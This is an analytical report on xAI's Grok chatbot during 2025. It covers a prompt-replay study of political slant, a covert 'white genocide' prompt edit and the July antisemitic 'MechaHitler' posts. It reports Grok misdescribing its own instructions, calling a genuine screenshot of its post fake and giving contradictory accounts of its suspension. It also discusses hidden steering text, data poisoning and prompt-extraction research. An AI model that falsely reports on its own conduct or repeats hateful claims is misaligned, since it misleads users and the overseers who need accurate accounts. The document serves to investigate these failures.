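The public prompts also let outsiders test how changes to them affected Grok's answers. In September 2025 The New York Times published the results of a prompt replay, in which reporters ran Grok with old system prompts to reconstruct how earlier versions had answered. They asked it 41 political questions from an ideology survey by NORC, a social research organization at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface xAI sells to developers, which lets users supply their own system prompt. The reporters could therefore load the prompt xAI had published on a given date, ask the questions, and repeat the process with the next version. They went through thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

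This method keeps the questions the same and changes only the prompt, so a consistent change in the answers is good evidence that the prompt caused it. Comparing the live bot's posts from May and July doesn't isolate the prompt's effect, because the users, threads and news also differed.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to judge "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that data and analysis "suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Several studies support the earlier statement, which Musk had objected to, that violence from the American right tends to be deadlier.

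The Times found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to the passage that FlowingData reproduces.

The first update after the "MechaHitler" posts shifted Grok's answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. The leftward shift presumably came from the deletion of the "politically incorrect" line on the night of 8 July. If so, the line had considerably affected the political slant of Grok's answers, which makes its absence from xAI's apology more striking. But the prompt of 11 July moved the answers right again before the line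 was restored, and its instructions to distrust the mainstream press and think independently were apparently enough to do so.

The jump also affects how to read the study's most quotable comparison. On 8 July Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders, and on 11 July it dismissed this as "subjective fluff" and counted two. Two public prompts were in force at different times on 8 July, and the first answer sounds more like what the prompt without the line would produce. If so, Grok gave that answer when it was further left than at any other time that summer, and part of the shift over the next three days was a return towards its earlier position.

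As a control, the reporters put the same questions to what The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", a version that xAI offers to businesses without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This allowed the reporters to attribute most of the slant to the instructions rather than to the model's training. The similarity also helps explain Musk's complaint about the foundation model, since he regards those competitors as left-leaning.

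The Decoder concluded that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices, and the evidence for that is good on these 41 questions. xAI's staff wrote the instructions, uploaded them under the company's name and in one case restored them after a scandal, so a rogue edit is a poor explanation for the general direction. The leftward movement on social questions is harder to attribute to anyone's intent. The Times thought it might mark the limits of Musk's control through prompts. Alternatively, the instructions may have been about sources and independence, and a model told to reason for itself may lean different ways on taxes and abortion. Under either explanation, someone could have steered Grok and got a result nobody had asked for.

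The number of answers that moved each way is weaker evidence than it seems. If 21 moved right and 14 moved left, 35 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The reporters repeated each question many times, which makes the movement on each one more certain, but the sample is still only 41 questions. The division by subject is more persuasive, because chance would not separate the economic questions from the social ones. heise online reported that the gap between subjects had grown with the updates.

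### What the replay left out

None of this tested what happened on 8 July, because the Times used the instructions that xAI had published, which do not include the eleven revived lines. The Times also set out to measure political lean, and a bot's lean on taxes or abortion is weak evidence of whether it will praise Hitler when a stranger invites it to. xAI disclosed the text of the revived lines late on 11 July, so someone could add them to the 6 July prompt and see how Grok responds to a provocative thread.

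The questions also came without the thread, search results and earlier replies that the bot works from on X. A survey question has hardly any tone to match, so the revived instructions about tone would have had little to apply to. At least one later version of Grok's prompt also said the model could ignore the format when a user tried to force a political question into a set one. Such a rule can change the answers to a questionnaire without changing much else.

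The Times's own example shows how much a replay can differ from the live bot. In June, Grok wrote on X that violence from the right had been more frequent and more deadly, and Musk rebuked it. When the reporters replayed the May prompt, which should have been the closest to the June bot, it declined to answer the question. xAI may have revised the prompt in the meantime. If it did not, the same instructions produced an evasion through the API and a plain statement on X, where the bot had a thread to read and posts to search. The difference could also be due to random sampling, although the reporters asked each question repeatedly.

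The prompts that the Times replayed were used with two different models, because Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, according to PolitiFact. If the reporters ran every prompt on one model, they isolated the effect of the wording, but the public never received some of the reconstructed answers. If they switched models to match the one in use at the time, the answers are closer to what users saw, but the switch may explain part of the change between 8 and 11 July. The study is therefore better evidence of the direction in which xAI's wording pushed Grok than of what any user would have read on a particular day.

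### The line's return on 15 July

xAI had the "politically incorrect" line in Grok's instructions on 6 July, removed it on 8 July and restored it a week later, which gave outsiders something like a natural experiment. If the line had been the main cause of the "MechaHitler" posts, restoring it should have led to similar posts.

Reporters disagreed at first about whether the permission to be politically incorrect had returned to Grok's prompt. On 15 July xAI announced that it had corrected Grok 4's habits of searching for Musk's opinions and taking its surname from a meme. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the permission in the prompt on GitHub. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI had apparently removed it, along with a line about a "fantastic" dry sense of humor. Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now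 barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* reported that xAI had briefly removed the permission and then restored it.

The separate files probably explain much of this. Willison linked two different revisions from that day, one of them to a file for Grok 4 alone. The Decoder had already found that Grok 4's prompt allowed politically incorrect statements after xAI had deleted the permission from Grok 3's, so the line was never absent from all of xAI's products at once. BusinessGhana also quotes as new an instruction to consult diverse sources and assume that the media are biased, but that text is almost word for word what xAI had uploaded on 6 July. This fits The Decoder's later description of an earlier prompt coming back. The permission that disappeared may have been a differently worded one from the days between.

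The Decoder's list of Grok's blunders, compiled after the Times study in September, includes no second outbreak on the scale of 8 July. This counts against the public line as a sufficient cause, as do the 31 hours before the upstream update. But the absence of a second outbreak is weak evidence, because too much else had changed by 15 July. The bot was moving to a new model. xAI had deleted the revived instructions, introduced checks before publication and promised closer monitoring. It had also instructed Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of earlier Groks, Musk or xAI. An extra rule for Grok 4 barred it from trusting outside sources about its own identity, and xAI soon strengthened the rule by adding "even when asked".

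Any of these changes could have suppressed an effect that the line still had. The earlier 31 hours are the better comparison, because the model was the same and the new safeguards did not exist yet. Even so, neither period rules out the possibility that the line made things worse in combination with the revived instructions. The bot had both on 8 July, but after 15 July it had only the line, along with more safeguards.

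Restoring the line is some evidence of the company's intentions, however. xAI chose to use the wording again within a week, knowing that most commentators blamed that wording for the posts. People at the company evidently believed their own diagnosis, or thought the risk acceptable with the other measures in place. Keeping the line after 15 July was a considered decision, but no one can prove that the first upload on 6 July was.

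### Changes that leave no trace in a prompt

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its instructions. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suspected that xAI had done this in July. She thought the antisemitic replies probably came from a "soft launch" of Grok 4, in which xAI connected the new model to the bot before its official release, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. If so, she said, fixing the problem would probably require retraining, and filters or prompt changes would only be "Band-Aids".

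xAI's account contradicts her, since it put the cause outside the model. Nothing in the repository can decide between them, because the same file would accompany either model. Running the instructions of 8 July on both models, with the same threads, would help. If Grok 3 produced the posts, Ringer's explanation would be unnecessary. If only Grok 4 did, xAI would have to explain what was answering its users that day.

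The Decoder's April tests are a clearer warning about relying on published text. Grok no longer named Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation, although its prompt was reportedly unchanged, and its answers on climate change and Trump's treatment of democracy had become more cautious. The Decoder suggested that xAI might be fine-tuning the model on its servers or adjusting the probabilities of certain outputs. Either would change Grok's answers without any edit to its instructions.

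The climate answers had other possible causes. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quoted a researcher who found misleading claims in about 10 percent of Grok's climate output, a pattern he did not see in the other major models. The article also noted that Grok draws on posts from X, where climate denial is common. To outside observers, a change in the bot's search results can look the same as a change in what its owners want.

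The April tests took place before xAI published Grok's system prompts, so The Decoder had no official text to check the company's statements against. Repeating the tests today would give stronger evidence, because the researcher could check the public file on both dates. That evidence would still depend on the file being complete, and events in July showed that it might not be. The Decoder reported a call for xAI to be open about its other means of control as well, and Babuschkin replied "Good point", but the repository's description still covers only prompts.

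## What Grok said about its own instructions

The edit of 14 May is missing from xAI's public prompt history, but Grok's replies that day seemed to describe it. AFP reported that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with South Africa, it answered that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI". Many people read this as a confession. Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, called such replies "the closest we'll get to a smoking gun" for Musk's involvement, but added that chatbots invent convincing stories and that Grok might be telling people what they wanted to hear.

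### The replies of 14 May

Grok made some of these statements when nobody had asked about its instructions. In a thread about a congressional hearing, a user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, spreads misinformation. Thompson (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* that Grok wrote an equivocal paragraph about him, then turned to South Africa, writing "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real" and calling the "Kill the Boer" chant racially motivated. Another user asked, in cruder words, whether we are all doomed. According to Quartz, Grok connected the question to white genocide, "which I'm instructed to accept as real".

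Grok made other statements in response to an accusation. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports replies obtained from several accounts, in one case by asking whether someone had programmed Grok to discuss white genocide. Grok answered that it "appears I was instructed" to do so, citing posts by X users and press reports about its odd behavior. It named Musk as the likely source of the instruction because of his public statements on the subject. Anyone following the news that afternoon could have given the same answer without seeing Grok's instructions.

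Grok also denied on the same day that it had been instructed. CNN's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot brought up ‘white genocide’ in unrelated queries* quotes a reply that began "I was not instructed to accept white genocide in South Africa as fact". In the same thread, Grok attributed its earlier claim that it had been instructed to "specific user-provided facts, which I must respect in this context". When CNN asked why the replies continued, Grok blamed its failure to drop a wrong topic once it had introduced it. Someone later deleted both statements from the thread, along with many of the original replies, so the deletions don't show which version xAI thought was true.

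### The text Zeynep Tufekci received

Grok gave the most detailed version to Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, on Wednesday 14 May, a day before xAI's statement. Landymore reproduced the text, which Grok called the "verbatim" instruction in its system prompt. It began by telling Grok that "you are to accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", including the claim that farm attacks and the chant were racially motivated. In this version, Grok was to acknowledge that the issue was complex but make sure this perspective appeared in its responses "even if the query is unrelated".

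If the text is genuine, its last clause, which covers unrelated questions, fills the biggest gap in xAI's account, and Grok's replies about baseball followed the instruction. But that clause is also the easiest one for Grok to have invented. By Wednesday afternoon, users across X were complaining that Grok brought up South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and a model asked what instruction caused this would be likely to produce one that covers them.

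When Tufekci shared the text, she noted that Grok might have made it up. In a later column, quoted in *Grok Goes Bonkers Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025), she thought it just as possible that "Grok just fabricated a plausible story", since training makes language models good at producing convincing answers. Both possibilities worried her, because either a single engineer could alter what millions of people take to be true, or a chatbot had invented a document good enough to fool people.

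xAI's confirmation that someone had changed the prompt makes a complete invention less likely, but the company did not confirm any of the wording. One detail in the reply was almost certainly a guess. Grok told Tufekci that the instruction had entered its system on Wednesday, and a model has no way of knowing that unless the date is written into the text it receives.

Grok had reproduced its instructions correctly before, since the line that users extracted in February was real. There is also some evidence that text like Tufekci's would have been enough to cause the replies. According to Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, independent researchers got similar answers by adding sentences before prompts, telling the model always to regard the claims as true and to cite the chant. The sentences the article quotes don't mention unrelated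 questions, so xAI's edit may not have needed to mention them either. The experiment can't show which words xAI's bot received.

### Colin Fraser and the "Post Analysis"

Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, thought the verbatim text was false but the story behind it was roughly true. He thought Grok had pieced together an account of what "basically happened" from the available evidence, and he doubted that anyone had added a crude sentence to the system prompt.

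Several of Grok's replies referred to a "Post Analysis", which Fraser took to be a description of the user's post that xAI's software places in the model's input. He guessed that a separate model, invisible to users and with access to the web and to posts on X, wrote this description. If xAI had given the South Africa instruction to that second model, its analyses would have brought up white genocide for all sorts of posts, and Grok would have read about South Africa in what looked like a summary of the user's own post. Anyone who asked Grok for its system prompt would have found "nothing there", as Fraser put it, even though xAI was still steering the answers.

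The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) describes a user asking Grok who was sitting next to the actor Timothée Chalamet at a basketball game. Grok replied that the post "discusses South African politics", though the post did not mention South Africa. This reply makes sense if the model had received a false description of the post along with the post itself. The remark about "user-provided facts" in the CNN thread fits this explanation too, because a model could easily treat text that arrives beside a user's post as something the user supplied.

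The evidence is suggestive at best. A model might also misdescribe a photograph if its system prompt focused on South Africa. xAI said someone had modified the response bot's prompt, which sounds more like the crude addition that Fraser rejected, although the company may use "prompt" for everything the model reads. Fraser's idea later gained some support, because the upstream code path that xAI blamed in July could insert text in much the way he described.

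### What a model can report about itself

When a user asks Grok why it wrote something, the model predicts a likely reply, as it does for any other question. If the text it receives includes an instruction, the model can repeat it, sometimes word for word, but the instruction doesn't come with its author's name, a reason or a record of who approved it. The model will naturally attribute a line in its system prompt to its developer, because developers write system prompts. Grok would therefore say "my creators at xAI" whether Musk had dictated the line or an engineer had added it without approval.

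Timing also matters, because the model can read only its current instructions. On the morning of Thursday 15 May, Grok told CNBC that it "wasn't programmed" to endorse such ideas. By 11:08 AM Eastern time, Nolan and Smith (2025) had published *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, which included a long reply in which Grok described the instruction, explained how it had overridden its usual process and apologized. The off-topic replies had stopped the day before, presumably because xAI had removed the instruction. If so, the denial may have accurately described the current prompt, while the apology described text the model could no longer read. Grok's reply also mentioned that many of the posts had been removed, which it could only have learned from the conversation or a search.

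Research on other companies' models helps show how far to trust such answers. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Text in a prompt can therefore steer a model without appearing in its explanation, so a denial like the one CNBC received is weak evidence even when the instruction is still in place.

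Models do have some access to their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) planted the internal pattern for a concept in Claude models as they ran and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about a fifth of the trials. In another test, he put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident, but when he had planted the matching concept beforehand, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it.

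Models can also describe some tendencies they acquired in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky choices, using examples that never described this preference. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. If xAI had changed Grok by fine-tuning, Grok might have been able to report the resulting tendency, but Betley and colleagues did not test whether models could identify who had trained a tendency into them or why. None of these researchers tested Grok, and xAI has published no comparable test.

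### Answers that followed the news

Grok can search X and the web, so its explanations of itself changed as other people's explanations appeared. The Present Age (2025), a newsletter, reproduced an answer in which Grok said it was "not accurate" that its creators had instructed it. Grok blamed a "technical glitch" and an "over-weighted subset of training data", and linked to press articles after each paragraph. One link went to an NDTV report whose URL contained the words "instructed by creators", the claim Grok was rejecting. The training-data explanation conflicts with what xAI later announced.

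After xAI published its statement, Grok adopted that explanation too and added the joke about a "rogue employee". When users raised Grok's doubts about the Holocaust, it blamed a "14 May 2025 programming error", according to a Guardian report that Simanaitis quotes. The date matches the one in xAI's statement, but the statement did not mention the Holocaust, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. Grok's reply also wrongly suggested that historians still debate the death toll.

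The model has no reliable record of its own posts either. In early July, Grok answered a question in the first person as if it were Musk. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) reports that Grok then told several users a screenshot of the reply was fake, although the reporter had a screen recording of it.

Until xAI issued its statement in May, journalists sometimes had little to quote except Grok. *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, an article on a later scandal, objects to letting Grok act as "its own official spokesperson" because this gives the people who built it an easy way to avoid responsibility. The same objection applies to May, because a quotation from Grok about its instructions looks like a comment from the company, but nobody there has to stand by it.

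### The August suspension

On Monday 11 August 2025, X suspended the @grok account for less than half an hour, by users' estimates. When it returned, people asked Grok what had happened. Gizmodo (2025) collected three answers. Grok said that X had suspended it for inappropriate posts, that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and that there had been no suspension, only a rumor. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X* reported a fourth answer, in which Grok called the screenshot of the suspension a fake left over from the July "update error". That error was real but unrelated to the screenshot.

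The Gaza answer spread widely, perhaps because it made a good story about censorship. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reported that Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, and X gave no official explanation to support his version, but he was probably right that Grok didn't know. X's account systems or staff suspend accounts, and the language model need not receive any information about the decision. Gizmodo wrote that X had described the cause as "inappropriate posts", a phrase that appears in Grok's own reply, so Gizmodo may have reported the chatbot's guess as the company's position.

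### Which replies count as evidence

Grok's short asides of 14 May deserve more weight than its long explanations. In at least two separate threads, before xAI had explained anything, Grok wrote that it had instructions to accept white genocide "as real." It was replying to questions about Kennedy and about whether everyone was doomed, which gave it no reason to search for reports about its own behavior. The simplest explanation for the repeated wording is that its input included text with roughly that content.

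Researchers also use repetition to test extracted prompts. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito asked models for their hidden instructions in many different ways and used the agreement between the answers to estimate whether an extracted text was genuine. The wording of an invented prompt tends to vary more between attempts than that of a real one.

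By that standard, the evidence from May is weak. The recurring phrase is only a few words long, and reporters did not publish the exact times of the replies, so Grok could have copied a later reply from an earlier one it found on X. Landymore could not verify all the circulating screenshots. Tufekci's full text is even weaker evidence, because Defector, The Decoder and Platformer all relied on her single copy. Its opening matches the asides and probably reflects something the model had received, but no second copy supports the clause about unrelated queries.

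xAI's statement did not disclose which side Grok was meant to take, but Grok's asides suggest that the instruction told it to treat the claim as true. Grok's naming of Musk adds no evidence, because its stated reason was his public remarks, which anyone can assess directly.

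## What the pattern of the replies shows

The timing and subjects of Grok's posts, and what people had asked, are evidence whether or not Grok's statements about its instructions were true. In May the odd replies were about one subject, whoever was asking. In July they covered many subjects and often depended on what users had written.

### One subject under unrelated questions

When the baseball podcast asked about Gunnar Henderson, Grok first estimated his WAR, a statistic for how many wins a player is worth to his team. Its next sentence began "Regarding the South African context", although nobody had mentioned South Africa. Grok then discussed the "Kill the Boer" chant and attacks on farmers, and ended by saying that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide. Fortune (2025) found the same change of subject under pictures of scenery and posts about software. According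 to The Decoder, when users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok apologized and immediately returned to the subject of South Africa.

Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media he thought xAI was adding text about white genocide in front of whatever people sent. He argued that a subtler change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would have affected only relevant questions, whereas Grok was ignoring what people asked. Such a change would also have taken much longer, and this one looked quick and haphazard to him.

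The first reason is weaker than it looks, because fine-tuning can spill over in the same way. Mark Riedl, who directs the School of Interactive Computing at Georgia Tech, made this point, though he also suspected the system prompt. A model that overfits learns a few new examples too thoroughly and applies them where they don't belong. Riedl also thought xAI might have amplified the concept inside the model, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge, and said nobody does that by accident.

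The wording of the replies is better evidence of the cause than their sudden start and stop, since xAI could have produced the same timing by putting a fine-tuned model, prepared in advance, online in the morning and withdrawing it in the evening. A model trained on examples that endorsed the claim would probably have endorsed it, but Grok kept citing the court rulings and crime figures against it. Amplifying the concept inside the model might have made Grok raise the subject constantly without changing its opinion. But that would not easily explain why Grok answered the baseball question properly and then turned to South Africa as if somebody had asked about that too, or why it mentioned an instruction.

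Text in the model's input explains all of this. It also explains the hedging, because the instruction would have conflicted with what the model had learned about the subject. Riedl said models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with others. An instruction meant only for questions about South Africa could therefore have affected answers about baseball.

The next day xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt, so Guzdial and Riedl had correctly identified the method from the posts alone. They could not have determined from the posts who, if anyone, had approved the change. Deirdre Mulligan, an AI governance expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called the episode an "algorithmic breakdown" in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Her phrase describes the replies better than their cause, which the same article attributes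 to people dictating Grok's response.

### Data poisoning and the length of the episode

David Harris, who teaches AI ethics at Berkeley, raised the possibility of data poisoning, in which outsiders plant so much material that a model picks up their message. Posts planted in Grok's training data would have had no effect until xAI trained and released a new version, which is too slow to explain replies that stopped the day they began. Posts that Grok finds by searching X could affect it within minutes, and the first Afrikaner refugees were in the news that week.

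To cause these replies by poisoning Grok's search results, someone would have had to get posts about South Africa into the results for Gunnar Henderson, a baseball player, as well as for Max Scherzer, HBO and pictures of scenery. They would also have wanted Grok to take their side, but it mostly reported both sides. The confirmed edit to the prompt already explains most of the pattern.

The length of the episode is less certain than its cause. 404 Media wrote that Grok kept bringing up South Africa "all afternoon" and that the replies had subsided a few hours after they began. According to The Decoder, Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, first documented the replies on 14 May. Fortune, however, reported on 15 May that users had noticed the pattern "over the last few days". A single off-topic reply from 12 or 13 May would contradict xAI's statement that the change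 happened early on the 14th. Fortune's wording was probably imprecise, as the examples in the other reports date from 14 May.

There is also a gap between 3:15 AM Pacific, when xAI says the prompt was changed, and the afternoon, when the replies drew attention. At 3:15 it was already morning on the East Coast and midday in Europe, so a sentence added to every prompt should have produced strange replies at once. Perhaps few people noticed the early ones, or perhaps xAI's systems passed the change to users gradually.

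### The Holocaust reply of 15 May

In its reply about the Holocaust, Grok attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream sources" and said it was skeptical of the number "without primary evidence", but also called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable". The Decoder suggested that the reply was an unintended side effect of the South Africa edit, which reportedly told Grok to be broadly skeptical of mainstream narratives. The evidence that the edit included this instruction is the text Grok gave Tufekci.

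The timing counts against this explanation. X includes the time of posting in every post's ID number, so a link can date a post even after it has been deleted. In July 2025, 14 senators and two members of the House sent Musk a letter about Grok's antisemitism that links to the Holocaust reply (U.S. Senate, 2025). The ID in that link gives a posting time of 7:01 AM Pacific on Thursday 15 May, about 27 hours after the edit and the morning after the South Africa replies had stopped. If xAI had removed the edit by then, the edit could not have caused the reply.

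The standing prompt is a better candidate, because the Holocaust reply comes close to applying its "extremely skeptical" passage. If that passage caused the reply, the explanation is emergent drift rather than a rogue employee, since xAI had approved a general instruction and the model applied it to a subject its writers presumably never had in mind.

That case isn't conclusive. xAI announced when the edit was made but not when it was reversed, and a slow or partial reversal could have left some of it in place on Thursday morning. The standing prompt also didn't reliably produce Holocaust denial, since Grok gave orthodox answers on 21 May. One reply is too little evidence to distinguish a lingering edit from a rare failure under the normal instructions.

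The senators wrote that xAI had blamed the Holocaust comment on an "unauthorized modification", but that explanation came later from Grok, not from the company. Their letter links to xAI's statement, whose ID number dates it to 6:08 PM Pacific on 15 May. That was eleven hours after the Holocaust reply, so xAI had time to address the reply if it had noticed it.

### Dating the July replies

If the revived instructions were the only cause, the antisemitic and sharply partisan replies should all fall within the 16 hours from about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July to about 3 PM on Tuesday.

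Several of Grok's strange replies came before the scandal on Tuesday 8 July. Fast Company (2025) dated its first remarks about "subversive tropes" in Hollywood to Saturday 5 July, and Axios gave the same date for Grok's claim that Jewish executives "dominate leadership" in the studios. The posts that Gizmodo (2025) embedded are dated 6 July. Both dates can be right if Grok posted late on Saturday evening in the United States, when it was already Sunday elsewhere. Users who searched for strange replies after the scandal found some "dating back to July 5", according to Kiley, in *Never a dull moment on this platform*.

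Partisan replies also predate the update. Amin (2025), in *Did You Try 'Improved' Grok?*, reported that Grok was praising Project 2025, a conservative plan for remaking the US government, and blaming "Jewish execs". The Indian site NewsX published the article at 8:26 AM on 7 July, which was still Sunday evening in California. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described what may be the same reply, in which Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On Monday, in a post that MobileSyrup (2025) embedded, Grok was still defending its Hollywood claims and wrote that its response had "sparked heated debate, with some praising the candor", so it was already taking in other people's reactions to its own posts.

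| Reply | When it appeared (Pacific time) | Compared with the 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Grok blames Jewish executives for themes in Hollywood films (Axios, Fast Company) | Saturday 5 July | About two days before |
| Grok praises Project 2025 (Amin) | By 7:56 PM on Sunday 6 July | At least 27 hours before |
| Grok defends its Hollywood claims (MobileSyrup) | Monday 7 July | Almost certainly before |
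| Grok writes "every damn time" about the surname Steinberg | Morning of Tuesday 8 July | Inside |
| Grok condemns "Nazism and Hitler unequivocally" (Czopek) | About 3 PM on Tuesday 8 July | Around the end |

xAI's explanation therefore cannot cover all the antisemitism, but it may cover the worst of it. On Saturday Grok answered a leading question with an old stereotype, which it presented as the finding of unnamed "critics". The praise of Hitler, the "MechaHitler" posts and the unprompted attack on a surname that reporters collected are from Tuesday.

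The Hollywood replies also came before xAI published the line about politically incorrect claims. The partisan reply may have come after it, since Amin's article appeared almost four hours after xAI uploaded the line. The known event before the Hollywood replies is Musk's 4 July announcement that Grok had been improved, and xAI's July statement doesn't explain what the company had improved.

eWeek contrasted the July replies with one from June, in which Grok wrote that many factors shape media content and that claims of "Jewish control" are antisemitic. The contrast is striking, but it rests on one reply, and the July questions were more leading. Gizmodo's review of complaints from the holiday weekend suggests a broader change, because conservatives and progressives were both posting screenshots of replies that appalled them. When users told Grok that the budget cuts it blamed for the Texas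 flood deaths had not yet taken effect, it repeated the claim.

At about 6 PM in New York on Tuesday, shortly before or after xAI switched the bot off, Grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", as Czopek reported. The change of tone fits xAI's account that it had just removed the revived instructions. But Grok's explanation conflicts with that account, since xAI later said that the model did not cause the posts.

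### Whether Grok was copying its users

xAI said the update had made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Ha (2025), in *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’*. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users. The historian Angus Johnston replied on Bluesky, a rival social network, that these explanations were "easily falsified", because Grok had begun some of the abuse itself.

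The Steinberg thread is a good test of his objection. According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*, it started on the morning of 8 July, when a user posted a screenshot of a TikTok video of a woman reacting to a comment that women serve no purpose in the military except sex. Another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" Grok replied with its accusation and the remark about the surname Steinberg. The comment in the screenshot was crude about women but had nothing to do with Jews, and the question was neutral.

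Musk's explanation fails for this reply, because the user had not asked for anything offensive. xAI's explanation is harder to refute. Grok can read posts it finds by searching X as well as those in the thread. Nothing in Mediaite's description of the screenshot points to the troll account that Grok named, so Grok may have found that account's posts, and angry replies to them, through a search. If some of those replies already used the catchphrase about the surname, Grok copied it, and xAI's reference to "existing X user posts" was accurate. Anyone could check by searching for uses of the catchphrase about Steinberg from before Grok's reply, though the troll or the people who answered may have since deleted their posts.

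xAI's more specific claim, that the bot reinforced its users' leanings, still doesn't fit the thread, because nobody in the thread had shown any leaning about Jews. Of the three lines xAI blamed, the one encouraging the bot to offend people explains the surname remark better than the one about matching a post's tone. Johnston's objection therefore matters for assigning blame, because it points to the line with a political purpose.

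Many other posts from that day fit well with Grok copying the users it replied to, including its praise of Hitler beneath Torba's post and the replies that NPR traced to goading by neo-Nazi accounts. In those threads, users expressed hatred and Grok agreed, going further than the question required.

The Hollywood thread of 5 July falls between the two. A user wrote that enjoying films becomes almost impossible "once you know", without saying what. Another asked Grok, "once I know what?" Grok answered with "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity", and named Jewish executives only when a user asked whether "a particular group" was responsible. Grok stated outright what the users had only hinted at and, if xAI's dates are right, did so before the instruction about tone came back.

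Grok had also been copying its users' tone for months. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected more than a million posts from conversations with Grok between March and early October 2025 and used software to score them for abuse. Three people then read all 366 of the Grok replies that the software flagged to see what had led up to each. They found that toxic replies rarely came unprompted. Users had mostly either asked Grok to play a character or sworn at it and received the same language back. After one user swore at it, Grok gave a correct but profanity-filled explanation of why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water. On 17 March, it called a user a "dipshit" while correcting a claim about a Pentagon web page.

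These findings make xAI's mechanism more believable, but they also mean that the July update did not create Grok's habit of mirroring users. In the conversations that Migliarini and colleagues print, Grok usually copied users' tone but not their beliefs. When one user asked how a character from a Japanese cartoon would deal with "jewish subversion", Grok declined and called it "conspiracy stuff". On 8 July it was adopting users' beliefs too. The revived instructions or whatever xAI had changed by 4 July could have removed that limit.

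### Insults in other languages

Grok also went on tirades in languages other than English. Turkey banned it for insulting the country's president, according to Ha, and its Polish replies reportedly insulted politicians from rival parties.

An instruction to promote Musk's politics would not explain these replies, because it would favor one side in Poland and give Grok no particular reason to abuse the president of Turkey. Telling a model not to be afraid of giving offense could produce such replies in any language, with the user choosing the target. A supporter of either Polish camp could have got Grok to abuse the other by asking in a hostile enough tone. This suggests the update changed how Grok spoke more than which side it took.

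The English posts leaned more to one side. Besides Hitler, Grok praised Nick Fuentes, an American white nationalist, as Axios reported, and reporters found no comparable praise for the far left. The users may account for some of that, since neo-Nazis gathered to provoke the bot. The wording of the revived instruction may also have contributed, because it named "people who are politically correct" as those the bot need not fear offending. That phrase is hardly neutral in American politics, though it gives no guidance on Polish parties. Informed Comment (2025), the historian Juan Cole's blog, pointed out that the public instructions of early July, unlike the May edit, did not appear to order any particular hateful claim.

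The value of the Polish and Turkish posts as evidence also depends on when Grok wrote them. Posts from Tuesday 8 July would fit xAI's account of the update, but any from the weekend, like the Hollywood replies, would need another explanation.

### How many replies there were

Published counts for both episodes are rough. In *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, Wiggers (2025) reports that Grok brought up white genocide in reply to "dozens of posts" in May. That figure probably covers the replies people had noticed and shared by the time he wrote. If the instruction accompanied every question for several hours, the true number could be far higher.

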